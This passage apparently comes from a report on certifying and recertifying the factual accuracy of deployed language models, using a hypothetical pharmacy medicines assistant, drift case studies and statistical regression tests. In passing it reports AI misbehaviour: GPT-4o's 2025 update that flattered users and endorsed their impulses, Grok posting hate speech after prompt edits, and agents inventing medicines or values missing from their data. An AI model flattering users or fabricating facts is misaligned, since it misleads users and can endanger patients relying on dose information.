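Outside programming, a claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it, even if the claim was true, so these figures are not rates of false statements. The judge also made mistakes. In a check on about 120 claims, it agreed with human readers 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two human readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The comparison between search on and off is therefore more informative than the absolute figures, which a certifier could not check against a 5% limit.

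Search helped the models cite real sources more than it helped them report those sources accurately. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT's still contained something the source did not support. Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference between Claude and GPT comes from the kind of source each used. Claude cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT found more research papers, many of them PDF files that the models could not open from the search results. The medicines assistant could have a similar problem if its official leaflets were PDFs and the shops' pages were not.

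Models with search make few errors on easy questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in which perhaps 3% of the reference answers are wrong. They also found that models handled obscure facts worse than invented ones. A model often recognised that a made-up painting was unfamiliar and declined to answer, but guessed about a real painting in a local gallery. A model used in a pharmacy may therefore be more likely to guess about a rarely prescribed drug than about one that does not exist.

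*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave five Qwen3 models web search results to help them detect and correct hallucinations in text. Search generally improved both, and weaker models gained more, though even with search they could still trail the best models without it. The benefit also depended on whether the results were relevant and whether the model could pick out the useful parts.

AI agents with search can still recommend things that do not exist. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) asked agents to recommend "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. With search on, 49.4% of the distinct skills that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended did not exist. The search could show that a phrase appeared online, but not that it was the name of a real skill. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 6.5%, largely because it recommended nothing for more than half of the prompts. The paper concludes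 that search does not solve the problem, but its runs without search used a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they do not show whether search helped or hurt.

### Calculators, databases and agents

A model that uses a calculator still has to choose the numbers to enter. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this step by giving models simulated tools and requests that left out a required value, included irrelevant information or needed a unit conversion. All three problems lowered accuracy, and missing values lowered it most because models tended to invent them. In one example, a user asked for restaurants near Kumbo, Cameroon, and the tool required coordinates. The model supplied a point about 260 kilometres from the town. Berenstein found little progress in tool use by the end of 2025, except in Google's Gemini models, which had started from a low level.

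A dose calculator could turn such a slip into an overdose. Suppose it multiplies a child's weight in kilograms by 15 milligrams, and a parent says the child weighs 44 pounds, which is 20 kilograms. The right dose is 300 milligrams, but if the model passes on 44 without converting it, the calculator returns 660. If the parent doesn't mention the weight, the model should ask, but it may instead fill in a typical weight for a child, and the final answer will look just as precise.

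A model can invent facts when a database returns incomplete results. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested agents that explored databases on their own, including one of medical records. Some agents limited the number of rows their queries could return, so they received only part of a patient's medicine list. They then added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the patient's condition. Such inventions were rare overall, with average rates below 5% and often zero, and the paper suggests that this is because the models followed instructions to stick to the data. But if a database supplier lowered a row limit to improve speed, an accurate assistant could start guessing.

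Agents carry out several steps in a row and can build on an early mistake. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With a 2% error rate per step, a ten-step task has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The real figure could be lower, because an agent may notice a failed step and try again, or higher, because one error can cause others.

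In Fan and colleagues' conversations, where the models had to cite sources, hallucination became more common in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. At each turn, the models saw the whole conversation, including their own mistakes. The exception was programming, where the hallucination rate fell in later turns, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower. A certificate based on single questions therefore does not cover long conversations or tasks with many steps. The assessor has to test those as customers would use them, and count errors both at each step and in the final result.

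### Connecting the medicines assistant to web search

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 certification questions concerned medicines licensed after the model's training, and the model answered 30 of them falsely, half of its 60 false answers. The pharmacy then connects the assistant to web search. The assistant finds the official information on most of the new medicines, and only 5 of those 30 answers remain false. On the other 1,900 questions, search corrects 10 of the 30 errors but adds 45, because the assistant sometimes repeats an old dose from a forum or an exaggerated claim from a shop.

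| | False answers before | False answers with web search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions on new medicines | 30 | 5 |
| 1,900 questions on other medicines | 30 | 65 |
| Total | 60 | 70 |

With 70 false answers in 2,000, the assistant would pass a new test, which allows up to 83. The old certificate does not carry over, because at least 80 answers (4%) have changed. Much of the risk has also shifted from people who take new medicines to people who take established ones. The total does not show this shift, so the assessor should report the two groups separately.

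The new certificate would also be fragile. If the search engine later ranked shops a little higher and this added 20 false answers, the total would reach 90 and the assistant would fail. To have a stable meaning, a certificate for a system with retrieval should specify:

- The index: every document in it, with a hash of each file, and how the software divides documents into passages. Adding a document can push a better one out of the results.
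- Its date: a web index changes constantly.
- The ranking rule: the model that compares questions with passages, the number of passages it passes on and any step that reorders them. Rashtchian and Juan mention a reordering feature that Google launched to improve accuracy, and switching such a feature on or off would change which passages the assistant sees.
- The allowed sources: a list of permitted sites or publishers, and what the assistant does when none of them has the answer.

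The pharmacy can meet all four conditions with its own collection of leaflets, but not with a search engine that covers the open web. It could restrict the search to the official pages of the medicines regulator and the manufacturers, which would keep most of the benefit for new medicines and exclude the forums. The ranking might still change, but every result would come from a source the assessor had considered. If the pharmacy wants the whole web, the assessor can save the pages retrieved during the test as evidence of what was certified. The certificate would then cover performance only in the week of the test, so it would have to expire soon and the test would have to be repeated often.

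### Certifying faithfulness separately from truth

An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the retrieved passages support every claim in it. A false claim in an answer must either lack support in the passages or come from a passage that is itself false, so

share of false answers ≤ share of unfaithful answers + share of answers that repeat a false source

This suggests dividing the certificate in two. One part would cover the model's faithfulness to its documents, and the other the accuracy of the documents. If at most 2% of the assistant's answers are unfaithful and at most 1% repeat an error in a leaflet, no more than 3% are false. (With estimated rates, the assessor would also have to add an allowance for sampling error.)

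The division makes maintenance less work. When a manufacturer revises a leaflet, a pharmacist can check the new document without marking thousands of answers. When the host changes the model, the assessor can retest faithfulness without asking experts what is true. The division also clarifies who should fix an error. The publisher should correct an outdated leaflet, and the developer should fix a model that misreports an accurate one.

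However, the two parts are not fully independent. A model may be faithful to short, clear leaflets but unfaithful to long or contradictory ones, as GPT's trouble with research papers suggests. The faithfulness result therefore applies only to the kind of document tested. It probably covers a leaflet with a revised dose in the same format, but it does not cover journal articles.

Faithfulness tests also penalise a model for supplying the right fact from memory when the passages are insufficient. Fan and colleagues raise the related objection that these tests partly measure how well a model obeys an instruction to use only the supplied documents. For a general chatbot, this would be a poor substitute for measuring factuality. But a pharmacy may want that obedience, because its staff can check an answer against a leaflet but not against a model's memory.

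Customers are likely to read "faithful to its sources" as "true", so the certificate should name the sources in the same sentence, as in "faithful to the approved product information of 1 March". Naming them also helps customers judge how far to rely on the claim. Faithfulness to approved leaflets is close to what customers need, but an assistant restricted to open-web search results could be perfectly faithful to them and still repeat the old dose from the forum.

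## Observations of deployed models that changed

In the experiments above, researchers made each change themselves, so they knew what had changed and when. The pharmacy chain usually knows neither, because it just sends questions to a model name and gets answers back. Evidence about live services comes from outsiders who asked the same questions under the same model name at different times, and from developers who later explained what had gone wrong.

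### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On a second arithmetic test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and 67.6% of its final answers changed.

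Much of the fall came from GPT-4 no longer following an instruction in the questions to think step by step. In March this instruction raised its accuracy on the prime numbers by 24.4 points. By June its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, and it nearly always answered that the number was not prime, an answer that was right half the time. Other results went the opposite way. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 did better in June and GPT-3.5 did worse.

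A widely read reply, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost a capability. On this view, a model gets its capabilities from its long and expensive original training, which developers do not repeat, and later fine-tuning affects which capabilities it displays. The reply also noted that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. In the reply's own test of 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". Neither version seemed to be checking for divisors, so the June version did not seem to have lost that ability.

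Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. This result probably differs from the reply's because the two tests used different kinds of composite numbers. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composite numbers, more than half of which are even, while the reply used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The March model could apparently recognise an even number but not a product of two large primes.

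A certificate covers the answers people actually get, so the distinction between behaviour and capability does little to keep it valid. A customer who receives a false dose limit is not helped if the model can state the right one under a different prompt. The distinction does matter for repairs, because the pharmacy may be able to restore a lost behaviour by rewriting the model's instructions, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the pharmacy must supply a document containing it or use a different model.

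Some of the answers would have changed even if the model had stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) found that a single version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. A figure of 67.6% is far above that, but a change of one or two percentage points would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

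*ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly that year. Its score for answering questions about a supplied Wikipedia passage fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Its score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell back to 25.10% by September. Scores across the tests moved in steps, mainly between March and April and between June and July, which suggested two updates. Repeated testing can therefore show roughly when a model changed. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that GPT-4 might have got worse at some tasks while improving on most measures, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

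### One audit repeated over 13 months

The most thorough recent study, Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), tested language models for bias by having them act as investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and in their names, which signalled gender and origin. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks after that, with 248,400 model calls in all.

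The results cannot show whether any model's rate of false statements changed. But they are relevant to certificates because a bias audit, like a certificate, is a dated measurement of a model that somebody else controls, and New York City accepts such an audit as evidence for up to a year.

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which such evidence can go out of date:

- Version drift: the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it runs, for example the infrastructure, the safety filters or the default settings.
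- Product drift: the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to another model, or withdraws the model altogether.

In the terms of a truthfulness certificate, version drift changes the configuration and leaves the weights alone, while product drift brings in new weights or leaves nothing to test. None of the four models in the first audit was unaffected:

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened | Notice given | Provider's stated policy |
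|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 (OpenAI) | Behaved differently under the same name a year later; shutdown set for January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| gemini-2.0-flash (Google) | Shut down in June 2026 | 3.5 months | None for stable models |
| mistral-large-2411 (Mistral) | Retired in May 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (hosted by Together AI) | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the access route used in the audit | Only the removal date is on record | 2 to 3 weeks |

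The six companies whose documents Facchini examined promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice stated in their policies, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, so a company could change or retire a model before its 12-month certificate expired without breaking a contract.

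The surviving model, gpt-4.1, had a dated name that should refer to one fixed version, and the prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years. Facchini tested nine effects together, such as the advantage of a founder from an elite university, and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The elite-university advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and the 0.30 advantage of French names over white American names disappeared. But none of the nine changes was significant on its own under the strictest test, so the results are evidence that the overall pattern changed, not that any particular effect did. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite-university advantage was 0.38, and no effect had detectably changed.

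The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or put a different model behind the name, and the answers alone are not enough to determine which. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter a model's output, but the documentation does not record a change of this kind between the two tests. The 2025 records also lack the model name that the server reported, so the only evidence that gpt-4.1 answered is the saved program that sent the requests.

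Facchini's explanation is that a whole class of models can share a bias, but an audit result applies only to one model on one date. The elite-university advantage appeared in all 16 runs of the basic test and in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, but its size varied widely. Facchini developed this theory after collecting the first two of the three waves, so those waves illustrate it more than they test it. If the theory also holds for truthfulness, a successor to the medicines assistant will still make some false statements, but nobody can assume that at most 5% of its answers will contain them.

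A newer model can also shift a problem to something the old test doesn't measure. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's newer model cut the gap in amounts between elite and other founders from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement, even though the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

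Providers intend some model names to point to newer versions over time. On 8 October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It disclosed the redirect in a changelog, but the model's responses do not indicate it. In February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, which developers could reach under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). A study by Kirgis and colleagues, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested ChatGPT-5 twice in two months through a name of this sort and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

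An assessor should therefore certify a fixed version where one exists, but this gives only partial protection. Among the providers Facchini studied, only Anthropic promises without restriction that a fixed version will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights but a new safety filter.

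### Two updates to ChatGPT

Developers have information about their models that outsiders lack, and a few have published detailed accounts of updates that went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Testing each part of an update separately therefore cannot establish that the whole update is safe.

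The update's automated test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI tested for hallucination, but mostly used the results to track progress, not to stop a release. It has since said that hallucination and other behavioural problems can block a release.

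OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day, without announcing it beforehand. Late on 27 April it altered the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, users had talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with the altered system prompt, and the old model again. An assessor who tested only on 23 April and 30 April would probably have found nothing wrong.

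The second update involved a measured loss of factuality. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6 Luna that free users of ChatGPT had been using since 7 October, to make replies shorter and less flattering. OpenAI's own safety document, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), shows that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for HealthBench, its set of health questions, on which higher scores are better:

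| HealthBench test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |

These scores measure the quality of whole replies, so they cannot be converted into a rate of false answers. The average reply also became about 12% shorter. Giskard found that instructions to be brief can weaken a model's resistance to misinformation, but the published scores do not show whether brevity caused the new errors.

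Whether an update looks like an improvement depends on which version the assessor used as the baseline. Suppose the medicines assistant ran on Luna. On OpenAI's measures, the 29 October version would look better than the August model but worse than the 7 October version. If the assessor had certified the assistant on the 7 October version, they would need the missing error rates to tell whether the update stayed within the 1.3-point margin.

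Newer models in a family are not reliably more factual. Luna improved between August and early October, then lost part of the gain within three weeks. Giskard tested flagship models and found no significant gain over 18 months.

A user's subscription can also determine which model answers. Customers on OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans get the updated Luna only after they use up their allowance of messages to the main GPT-6 model. A customer who asks about a dose in the morning and again in the evening could therefore get answers from two different models.

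### Serving faults and differences between hosts

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English replies.
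- In the same week, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips. It sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration.

The third fault is the most worrying for factual answers. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 80% and a false one 20%, and the fault removes the top choice, only the false answer is left. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

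The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. For the medicines assistant, a fault in 0.8% of requests could add at most 0.8 points to the overall error rate, even if every affected answer were false. At 16%, the affected answers would need an error rate only about 8 points higher than usual to add 1.3 points, the whole margin. Averages also understate the harm to some users, because someone whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have follow-up questions sent there too.

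Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September, according to the status page *Model output quality* (2025).

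The same model's failure rate depended on where customers bought access. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. The routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service at its peak, and fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The other two faults did not reach either company's customers. Two pharmacies using the same model on the same day could therefore have had different error rates.

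Hosts of open models have even more freedom in how they run the models. A certificate for one host's service should not cover another's until an assessor has compared the two. The assessor can send both services the same questions on the same day, so that changes over time can't explain any difference.

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* lists three causes:

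- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make replies faster.
- On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, so it forgot why it had made its decisions.
- On 16 April a new instruction limited most final replies to 100 words. Later tests found that it had lowered quality by 3%.

Anthropic reversed all three changes by 20 April. It explained that they looked like a general decline because each affected different users at different times, and that neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. These were losses of coding quality, not measured increases in false statements. Developers who used the same models directly through the API saw no change, so a certificate for the API would have missed the problem.

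### Edited instructions at xAI

The clearest cases of a changed system prompt come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that someone had altered Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Musk, according to PolitiFact. On 14 May, another edit led Grok to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI called both edits unauthorised. Whoever made the May edit bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In response, xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing its system prompts.

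Publication did not prevent the next episode in early July, when xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk had complained that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media" (Fortune, 2025). An instruction like this changes which sources a model relies on, so it could change factual answers on many subjects.

Grok soon began posting hate speech. xAI blamed a separate change, a 7 July update to other code in the service that brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A hash of the published prompt would have revealed the edit about media bias but could have missed instructions that entered through other code. An assessor would have to record the complete text that reaches the model to detect both kinds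 of change.

A few days later, the problem returned through web search. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The new model was retrieving its predecessor's errors. xAI responded by editing the prompt again.

### Why outsiders cannot tell which layer changed

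An outsider sees only the model's answers, and changes in different parts of the system can produce the same errors. Someone who tested Claude in late August 2025 might have noticed more mistakes, but could not have known whether the cause was new weights, misdirected requests or faulty word selection. Even Anthropic struggled to tell the causes apart. Statistical tests can help show that a model's outputs have changed, but they do not identify the cause, which determines what the assessor has to do next. Restoring an old prompt or repairing a server can bring back the certified baseline, while new weights need at least a comparison with the old model and perhaps a full test.

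Small changes are also hard to detect from outside. Suppose an assessor asks the medicines assistant 2,000 fresh questions before and after an update that raises its false-answer rate from 3% to 4.3%. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the increase only about 60% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that none of the earlier studies it reviews, including *ChatLog* and those by Chen and colleagues, gives the size of the smallest change it could have detected.

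These cases also do not show how often an update breaks a certificate. Developers publish detailed accounts mainly when users have noticed a problem, so they rarely describe harmless updates or harmful ones that nobody noticed. The published failures could therefore overstate or understate the risk.

Deployers can at least rule out changes of their own. Facchini could rule out the prompt as a cause because the program had saved every prompt in both years, but there was no similar record of the model's reported name, and it cannot now be recovered. The pharmacy should save both the prompt and the reported name for every request. Even then, the same name does not guarantee the same behaviour. Between September and October 2026, the elite-university advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the server reported the same model name throughout. Facchini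 repeated the test only once, so the rise could be a real change or ordinary variation between runs.

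## Factuality regression tests as triggers for recertification

A served model can change without notice, so the pharmacy chain needs a routine way to check whether its certificate still holds. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that an assessor runs on every new version, and also on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. Depending on the results, the certificate continues, the assessor retests part of the assistant, or the assistant needs a new certificate.

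### What goes into the suite

For the medicines assistant, the suite might contain:

- Certified-domain questions: 2,000 recent enquiries in the customers' own words. Only this part gives an error rate that the assessor can compare with the certified 5%.
- Rare facts: seldom-prescribed drugs and unusual interactions.
- False-premise questions: ones that assume a wrong dose limit or ask about a drug that does not exist.
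- Questions to decline: for example, ones that no leaflet answers. Similar questions with answers belong here too, or an assistant that refused everything would get full marks.
- A sealed part: several hundred questions of each kind that the developer never sees.

The test questions that involve rare facts, contain false premises or should be declined are deliberately hard, so a 10% error rate on them does not invalidate the certificate. The assessor compares the new version's answers with the old version's answers to the same questions. Running the old version twice also helps, because some answers vary between runs of the same model.

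The assessor should choose questions without looking at how the old version answered them. If the old version had got them all wrong, the new version could only look better, and if the old version had got them all right, the new one could only look worse.

### Errors in public benchmarks

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for the rare-fact part. The researchers cut OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 short questions to 1,000. The original included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When they checked the sources for 1,218 of the remaining questions, they removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty ones. That choice would also make a successor to any of those models look more improved than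 it was.

The benchmark marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, while another gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Both score 50, but the first gives two and a half times as many false answers, so an assessor should keep the three counts separate.

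Wrong answer keys are common elsewhere too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in older tests, such as the maths set GSM8K, reappear in newer benchmarks built from those tests. Answer keys also go out of date. Jiang and colleagues add that some benchmarks supply outdated passages with their questions, which can lead a model to repeat an obsolete answer it would not have given from memory.

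Wrong answer keys can be found by looking for questions where many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when at least half of the models chose the same such answer. An automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions found the key wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%, so agreement among models is not enough reason to change a key without checking it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also used models to find suspect labels in fact-checking benchmarks, then had people confirm them.

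For the medicines suite, pharmacists can concentrate on checking the answer key for questions that the old and new versions answer differently. If the key has last year's dose limit, the test could count a correction as a new error. When both versions give the same answer, a mistake in the key doesn't change the comparison because it affects both scores equally.

### One update, two statistical tests

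Suppose the pharmacy receives an update, and the assessor runs both versions on the 2,000 certified-domain questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,900 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 35 |

The new version gives 15 more false answers, a worsening of 0.75 percentage points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether this could be chance. It uses only the 65 questions whose mark changed. If the update had not affected accuracy overall, each of these would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

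(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. By the usual 5% standard, the change is not significant.

A non-inferiority test asks whether the assessor can rule out a worsening larger than a margin fixed in advance. With b newly wrong answers, c newly right ones and n questions, the upper 95% limit on the worsening is approximately

(b − c)/n + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

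This comes to 0.75 + 0.66, or about 1.4 points. If the margin is 1 point, the update fails.

The non-inferiority test is the right one for a certificate because McNemar's test assumes that nothing has changed, and weak evidence is not enough to reject that assumption. Suppose the assessor had used only 500 questions and found 10 newly wrong answers and 6 newly right ones. The p-value from McNemar's test would rise to 0.32, which looks more reassuring, but the upper limit on the worsening would rise to 2.1 points. A developer could therefore pass McNemar's test by using fewer questions. With a very large number of questions, McNemar's test could detect a significant worsening of a tenth of a point, which is too small to matter.

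In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated testing an update that was slightly worse than the permitted margin, using 512 test examples. A rule that made this mistake, releasing any update without detectable harm, let the update through 93% of the time, while a non-inferiority test let it through 3% of the time.

McNemar's test is still useful for flagging a decline, especially in the version that *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends, which tests only for worsening and calculates the probability exactly. On the figures above, it gives a p-value of about 0.04, so it would flag the update. But failing to detect a decline would not have shown that the update was safe.

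### Choosing the margin and the number of questions

The certificate limits how large the margin can be. The medicines assistant has 1.3 points to spare, and changes in customers' questions or in the leaflets may use up some of that. A margin of 1 point allows up to ten more false answers per 1,000, and the assessor should be able to justify that figure before seeing any results.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) gives an example of such a defence. It used a margin of 3 points, which was less than the smallest gain (5.2 points) when moving from a model with 3 billion weights to one with 7 billion. Any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points would also have given the same verdicts. The same reasoning would not justify 3 points for drug doses, where the harm from an error matters more than the usual gap between models.

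Singh's sample-size formula assumes that the update has not really changed accuracy. If accuracy has fallen by δ, the margin m shrinks to m − δ. With d again standing for the share of questions whose mark changes, an 80% chance of passing then takes roughly

6.18 · d / (m − δ)²

questions. In the example, d is 3.25% and m is 1 point. An update that has not changed accuracy needs about 2,000 questions, one that is half a point worse needs 8,000, and one that is 0.75 points worse needs 32,000.

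These numbers would be larger if the two versions answered different questions. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that using the same questions for both models cut the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose marks are unlikely to change. They removed almost half of the questions in one large benchmark and kept most of those whose marks changed. An assessor who does this must still divide by the original number of questions, or the decline will look too large.

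### Negative flips

The 40 newly wrong answers are negative flips, a term from research on image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that are negative flips, which is 2% here. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language tasks after even the slightest changes in training. Some later work instead divides by the number of items the old model got right, which gives a much higher rate when the old model was often wrong.

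Negative flips matter to customers even when the average improves. Someone who has asked about the same medicine for a year has learned to trust the answer and may not notice when it becomes false. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor named the howler monkey.

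*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved accuracy only slightly. It reduced them by training a small add-on that keeps the new model compatible with the old one, while preserving most of the accuracy gain. Other methods train the new model to imitate the old one or combine several models' answers. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses negative flips caused by preference training.

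Teaching a model to decline can also make it lose correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds refusals to a finished model without changing its answers, and sets the refusal threshold based on how many previously correct answers would be lost. This suits a certified assistant because the only new behaviour is a refusal.

A pharmacy could also keep the old model running and send it the questions the new one is likely to get wrong, but those questions are hard to identify in advance. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of open models and found that no single warning sign worked best in every case. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while differences between the two models' output probabilities helped more often on harder maths and programming. A service that switches between two models is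 also a new configuration, so the assessor would have to test the combination.

### Marking only the answers that differ

Pharmacists' time is the main resource a factuality test uses. Balachandran's DISCERN procedure saves much of it because people mark answers only to questions on which the two versions of the model disagree.

DISCERN first applies the disagreement rule, which requires no marking. If disagreement is too high for the update to pass, DISCERN sends a random selection of the differing answers to human markers and weights each result to account for the answers left out. For example, if it selects half of them, each one counts double. After each mark, it recalculates a range for how much worse the updated model is. It approves the update once the whole range is below the margin, and raises an alarm once the whole range is above zero. The range is wide enough to stay valid however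 often the assessor checks it, so the assessor can safely stop early.

If the versions disagree on a share ρ of questions and the margin is ε, the number of marks needed grows roughly as ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for a test that doesn't look at disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, harmless updates that needed marking took a median of 327 marks, compared with 2,906 when people marked every question. The procedure caught 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 tests of harmless ones. On fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, it caught about 92%.

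An AI judge can choose which disagreements pharmacists mark. A poor judge wastes their time but cannot invalidate the verdict, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being selected. The choice must not depend on whether the answer turned out to be wrong. For example, if the pharmacy marked answers because customers had complained about them, it would overestimate the harm.

DISCERN's guarantee does not cover judged free text, but the medicines assistant's assessor could apply it to a narrower question by extracting the daily limit from each answer and comparing the numbers. Warnings and explanations would still need ordinary marking.

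### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 questions come from people with kidney disease, and this group accounts for 12 of the 40 newly wrong answers but only 2 of the 25 newly right ones. The model's error rate on their questions has risen by 5 percentage points, compared with 0.75 points across all 2,000 questions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore test each group, or slice, separately and release an update only if every slice passes. The tests don't need the stricter standard normally used when running many at once, because a harmful update is released only if the slice it harms passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are.

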